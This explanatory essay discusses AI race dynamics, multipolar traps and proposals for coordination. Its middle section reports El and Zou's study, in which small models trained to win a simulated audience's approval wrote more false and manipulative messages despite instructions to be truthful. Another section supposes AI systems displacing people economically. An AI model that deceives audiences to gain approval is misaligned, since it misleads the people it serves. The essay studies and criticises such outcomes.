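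The argument about fragility is plausible but one-sided. Trade spreads some shocks but softens others. For example, a country whose harvest fails can buy grain abroad. Trade is most dangerous when a shock hits many suppliers at once. Not every catastrophic risk has grown, either. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, although more countries now have them.

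In this account, AI makes other technologies more effective. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni-use" because anyone with access to it can use it to pursue their goals more effectively. Fabio Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a drug discovery program that normally avoided toxic molecules. They changed it to seek toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of these substances, and making them is a serious obstacle. But the program was nowhere near AGI, and they had to change little more than its objective function.

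AI can also help people develop vaccines, detect pollution and save energy. The speakers doubt that this will balance the harm, because companies and armies invest most in uses that bring them profit or security. Hagens also doubts that greater efficiency will reduce energy use. He relies on the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. A more efficient technology uses less energy per task, but it makes new tasks affordable, and people spend the savings on other things that use energy. Hagens says energy efficiency has risen 36 per cent since 1990 and energy use 63 per cent. These figures don't show that efficiency caused the increase, because population and incomes also grew. In rich countries, better home insulation usually does save energy, though less than engineers predict.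 The paradox is more likely to hold for a cheap, general technology that creates new industries, which is how the speakers see AI.

### From advertising to harm

Schmachtenberger's most detailed example is social media. He told Hagens that Facebook could have used the same technology to help people learn or to connect them across political divides, but it earned its money from advertising. Advertisers pay for attention, so the company measured engagement and built software to increase it. Posts that make people anxious, envious or angry often hold their attention. He blames this pursuit of engagement for loneliness, political polarisation, confusion about what is true, and body-image distress among "every young person". Users and society suffer these harms, while Facebook keeps the advertising revenue.

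Experiments support some of this chain. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by software. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking held people's attention. But after three months their political views were no less polarised than other users'. In an earlier experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. They became slightly happier and somewhat less polarised in their views on policy. Social media therefore seems to do some harm, but much less uniformly than Schmachtenberger suggests.

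Facebook's software chose among posts that people had written, but language models can also write the posts. El and Zou tested what happens when developers train a model to please an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three tasks: selling electronic products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities and chose between the messages. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning messages. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

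They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. "False claims" means misrepresentation of products in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | How often the audience preferred the trained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
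|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

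El and Zou's best-known figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, where the share of Qwen's messages containing it rose from 1.7 to 4.8 in a hundred. For sales and elections, their abstract lists the gain from one training run alongside the harm from another. For example, it reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deception, but deception rose by only 5.7 per cent in the run that produced that gain.

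The results also don't establish that the lies won the audience over. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any better, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Training may have made the models less careful in ways that had little to do with winning. The audience was also simulated, though El and Zou partly addressed this by showing real people pairs of sales messages from Llama. These people preferred the trained model's message in 520 of 925 comparisons, about as often as the simulated customers did. Real buyers can also check claims and return a product that isn't what the seller promised, which El and Zou acknowledge might reduce the harm.

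Companies can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower danger that requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor an AI that seeks power. They assume that economies and states are fairly well, though imperfectly, aligned with what people want, which Boeree and Schmachtenberger reject. But they argue that this alignment exists partly because institutions need people's work, and that AI could remove that need.

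People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so businesses have to employ people and sell them things they want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

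If AI does most work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. Wages will fall as a share of income, and people will have less to spend unless governments redistribute the profits. A state funded by taxes on AI companies will depend less on its citizens. Those companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic necessities.

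This helps explain why living standards rose so much in an economy that Schmachtenberger considers misaligned. If people prospered because employers and governments needed them, past progress gives little assurance about a future in which people aren't needed.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without much of their citizens' labour. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway, however, was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue for the public. Voting can evidently protect people even when the state needs their work less. But Norwegians still staff the government and the army, and AI might eventually replace them there.

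*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who lose their jobs could protest, strike or elect governments that restrict AI. They are most likely to succeed while employers and the state still need them.

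## What the speakers proposed, and who took the ideas up

Boeree and Schmachtenberger make most of their proposals in the last eleven minutes. They want companies to aim at more than profit, and technologists to study risks as seriously as opportunities and connect that work to governance. They also want countries to cooperate, and everyone to take precautions where harm is irreversible. The largest proposal, the third attractor, comes up about half an hour in. They explain none of these proposals in much detail, but Schmachtenberger's conversation with Hagens adds some of the missing detail.

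There are four ways to loosen a multipolar trap: changing what each party gains from its choices, how much the parties trust one another, what they know, or who can punish those who break an agreement.

### The third attractor

In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Schmachtenberger used the term "third attractor" before he spoke to Boeree. The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022) presents an interview he gave about it to the media channel Rebel Wisdom.

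Schmachtenberger explained the idea to Hagens on The Great Simplification as a way out of a dilemma. He argued that if markets go on running the world, AI will help them grow faster and push more costs onto others, which leads to catastrophe. A central AI might track those costs and plan around them, but then the world would be run by a single system that nobody could check if it failed or fell into corrupt hands. Benjamin Life, in an essay excerpted in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, adds that the obvious cure for each failure pushes society towards the other.

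Schmachtenberger wants a new way for people to decide things together, wiser than democracy or markets. It would be strong enough to coordinate the world but have checks and balances. He points out that democracy relied on the printing press, and he thinks computing could support new institutions in a similar way. In one small example from 2015, Taiwan's government used Polis, a program that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to look for rules on Uber that most participants could accept. Such tools can show what people agree on but can't make a rival company or country comply.

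The third attractor is mainly a proposal about enforcement, but it leaves open who the enforcer would be. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that putting it into practice is "a real tricky thing". Boeree told Topol that she doesn't know how to avoid both tyranny and "self-terminating chaos".

The dilemma may be less strict than Schmachtenberger thinks, because an authority can be strong in one area and weak in all others. The fish farmers need someone who can inspect filters and fine offenders, but that person needs no other powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in most countries, yet it cannot tax anyone or command an army. Its record is mixed, since North Korea left the treaty that requires the inspections in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. AI is also harder to police than uranium because it has so many uses. But training the largest models takes enormous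 data centres, which are hard to hide, so a body with narrow powers could at least oversee that step.

### Wider aims, closer study of risks, and precaution

This proposal changes the payoffs because a company with wider aims would value its choices differently. In Schmachtenberger's very demanding version, which he described to Hagens, a group can safely build a superintelligence only if its own goal is "the thriving of all life in perpetuity". That rules out any company racing for profit and any state racing for power. He thinks no list of measures can capture that goal, so the builders would also need wisdom, which he defines as seeing the difference between what one would do by following the measures and what one should do. He doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether a group has this wisdom, and every competitor could claim to have it.

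Hagens asked whether small charities could build AI for the good of all life, or whether armies and large companies would outcompete them. Schmachtenberger replied that "it doesn't look good" unless enough people agree to slow the race down.

OpenAI's history supports this pessimism. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, though it kept its stated mission and the non-profit's formal control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many.

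Studying risks more seriously would change what developers know. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that people who focus on opportunities tend to be the ones who rush ahead, so the leading developers may be unusually optimistic. In Grace's model, one confident developer can draw a worried rival into the race. If the optimist learned from better research that the rival's fears were justified, both would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Research could also show that the danger is small, in which case both would race. The speakers don't say who could stop a project because of such research, or how bad the findings would have to be.

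To see the case for precaution, suppose a new system has a 90 per cent chance of bringing society $10 billion in benefits and a 10 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of irreversible damage. Releasing it now would cost society $11 billion on average. If a year of testing costs $1 billion and would reliably show whether the system will do the damage, waiting is worth $8 billion on average. But if a rival will release a similar system immediately, one company's testing no longer prevents the damage, and that company pays for the tests and loses customers. Precaution therefore has to bind all the competitors, but the principle alone doesn't make them agree.

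The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution forbids everything, because waiting has risks too. Delaying a useful medicine, for example, can lead to deaths. The speakers' focus on irreversible harm partly answers this objection by identifying the steps that need the most care. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is such a step because the company can't recall the copies, whereas it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. The speakers don't say how likely or how large an irreversible harm must be before precaution should apply.

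### The calls to slow down, and the lawsuit

AI researchers had promised to cooperate years before this conversation. Metacast's *The Scouts* (2025), a podcast episode featuring Boeree, traces the effort to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. In 2017, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis were among those who endorsed a principle that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. By 2025, according to the podcast's summary, competition between companies and countries had largely overwhelmed that commitment.

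Some leaders tried again in 2026. In July, senior employees of several AI laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a signed statement and asked the government to support a global effort. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Amodei foresaw a legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

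Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. They don't object to companies asking the government for rules. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), a longer version of the same story, reports that they also don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

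The plaintiffs therefore accept restraint by companies acting alone, which the speakers think competition punishes, but oppose the joint restraint that could work. People who buy fish could make the same complaint about a pact to run filters, since it would raise the price of fish. American law gives the complaint some support. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. But the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public may not amount to one. The law also has a good reason behind it, since companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety could use the same talks to protect their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

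### The White House accord

On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal monitoring, external audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

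On 3 December the companies set deadlines, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

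The accord is weak evidence for cooperation on the race itself. None of its commitments requires a company to slow down, and Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could still improve trust by showing each company that its rivals are taking precautions, but only if the auditors are independent and rivals learn what they find. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not address the fear that China will race ahead.

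### When groups escape the trap

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, studied how people manage shared resources that anyone in a group can use up. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that many groups avoid depleting these resources without a central authority or private ownership.

One of her cases is the fishing town of Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had fought over the best spots. In the 1970s they settled on listing the fishing sites each September, spaced far enough apart that the nets wouldn't block one another, and drawing lots for them. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The rule was easy to enforce, because anyone who took a good site out of turn would meet the fisher whose day it was.

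Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested similar ideas in a laboratory in 1992. Groups of eight people drew on a shared resource that paid less as they used it more heavily. Groups that couldn't talk earned about a fifth of the most they could have made. Groups that could talk repeatedly earned almost three quarters, though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90 per cent after paying for the fines. Groups that could fine one another but not talk earned less than groups that could do neither, because they wasted money on fines. This supports Amodei's request for permission to talk, although eight people in a laboratory have much less at stake than AI companies.

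From the field cases, Ostrom drew eight conditions that lasting arrangements tend to meet.

| Ostrom's condition | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly met: few companies can afford to train the largest models, but a new one needs no licence |
| Rules that suit the circumstances and share costs fairly | Unclear: the accord has the same deadlines for a chipmaker as for model developers |
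| Those the rules affect can help change them | Met for the companies, but hardly for the public |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Just starting, with auditors whom each company hires for itself |
| Penalties that begin small and grow | None in the accord; EU law provides for fines, but only for models on the European market |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | None under the accord |
| A government that lets users make their own rules | In doubt while the antitrust suit is unresolved |
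| Local rules that fit into larger ones | Weak: no international body can enforce limits on AI development |

Only a few companies lead AI development, which is an advantage over most of her cases. But much of the harm from AI falls on people outside those companies, whereas Alanya's fishers suffered from their own conflicts. Small initial penalties also work only if the group can survive the first offence, which it may not if the offence involves a catastrophic AI. Ostrom herself thought global problems were harder. In 1999 she and four colleagues warned that we have only one planet, so we can't try again on another after a mistake.

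Her work therefore gives more support to narrow agreements than to a general slowdown. All AI companies lose if a dangerous model escapes or is stolen, so they have reasons to share warnings and inspect one another's security. An agreement to give up profits for the sake of outsiders would need the outsiders, or a government acting for them, to help make and enforce the rules.

### Boeree's TED talk and the reply

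Boeree made the argument at a TED conference on AI in October 2023. According to Video Highlight's summary of the talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, she cited agreements to protect the ozone layer and reduce nuclear weapons as proof that people can escape such traps. She thought that regulation might help but that AI companies' leaders had the most influence. She wanted them to put the common good above their own success, and to compete on security and alignment research.

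Boeree then asked for feedback on the talk in *ted talk on moloch and ai*, a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory praised nearly all of the talk but doubted this part. The commenter wrote that leaders willing to stop competing might get fired, so how much they lose by holding back matters more.

This is consistent with Boeree's account of Moloch. A few months later she told Topol that even "perfectly enlightened" leaders would remain trapped. Her race to the top works only if safety helps companies gain customers, investors or permission to operate. For example, if governments bought AI only from companies that had passed an independent audit, a careful chief executive could justify the cost of safety to the board.

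### Who used the ideas

The video had 265,987 views and about 7,500 likes on the YouTube channel Win-Win with Liv Boeree, according to an undated copy of its page. That is a large audience for a 91-minute conversation, though not everyone counted as a view necessarily watched to the end. Boeree also included the conversation in the short reading list she gave Hear This Idea.

The clearest sign that the conversation influenced someone else is an essay on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Its author calls technological capitalism a misaligned superintelligence and credits Schmachtenberger's conversation with Boeree for the argument. The author concedes that rising living standards make the system look partly aligned, then asks how wise and caring people could gain a competitive advantage instead of withdrawing from the contest. This is a better question than whether leaders are willing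 to be good, but the essay doesn't answer it.

Kristian Rönn, who founded a carbon accounting company, names both speakers in the acknowledgements of his book *The Darwinian Trap*, according to Jim Rutt in The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*. Rönn writes about "Darwinian demons", pressures that reward behaviour which damages everything around it. He had already heard of Moloch but chose a name that stressed natural selection. He told Rutt that he would probably use "Moloch" if he were writing now, because Boeree's TED talk had made it better known. Nothing he told Rutt connects the book to the 2023 conversation.

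One of Rönn's examples shows that not every bad incentive is a multipolar trap. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set such aggressive sales targets that its employees opened accounts without customers' consent. The bank could have changed those targets without waiting for its rivals.

Others have also taken up the idea of the third attractor. Manifest Nirvana's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor*, a series of conversations about the future of civilisation, credits Schmachtenberger with popularising the term. He was already using it in 2022, so the organisers may not have taken it from his conversation with Boeree.

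*Aligned Economic Systems* (Owocki and Schmachtenberger, 2026) offers more practical remedies than the speakers did in 2023. Kevin Owocki co-founded Gitcoin, an organisation that uses cryptocurrency to fund open-source software. The joint byline appears on a preview copy of Gitcoin's website, which is weak evidence that Schmachtenberger wrote any of the text. The article repeats the 2023 claim that the financial system is a misaligned superintelligence, but describes it as maximising the number of transactions, whereas Schmachtenberger said in 2023 that it maximises capital.

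Some of the evidence in the article is poor. It says that American house prices have risen fivefold relative to incomes since 1970, but the ratio has roughly doubled. It also credits the economist Oskar Lange with a formal proof that the price system can perform any computation, but his well-known 1967 essay only compares the market to a computer informally.

The remedies include cooperatives owned by workers and customers, local investment funds and a different way to pay investors. A company would repay a fixed multiple of the original investment out of its revenue and then owe the investor nothing more. This would remove the permanent pressure for higher profits, but it would suit a steady local business much better than an AI laboratory. If investors can at most double their money and lose it all when a company fails, more than half of the companies they back must succeed for them to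 make a profit. Few people would finance a very risky project on those terms if a rival offered unlimited gains.

Researchers and policymakers rarely seem to cite the conversation. In the July 2026 statement, AI employees describe almost exactly the same trap as Boeree and Schmachtenberger, and Kulveit and colleagues also write about competition that works against human interests. But game theorists had studied such traps for decades, and Alexander had popularised the name Moloch nine years before the video, so the resemblance doesn't show that any of these people got the idea from the conversation.
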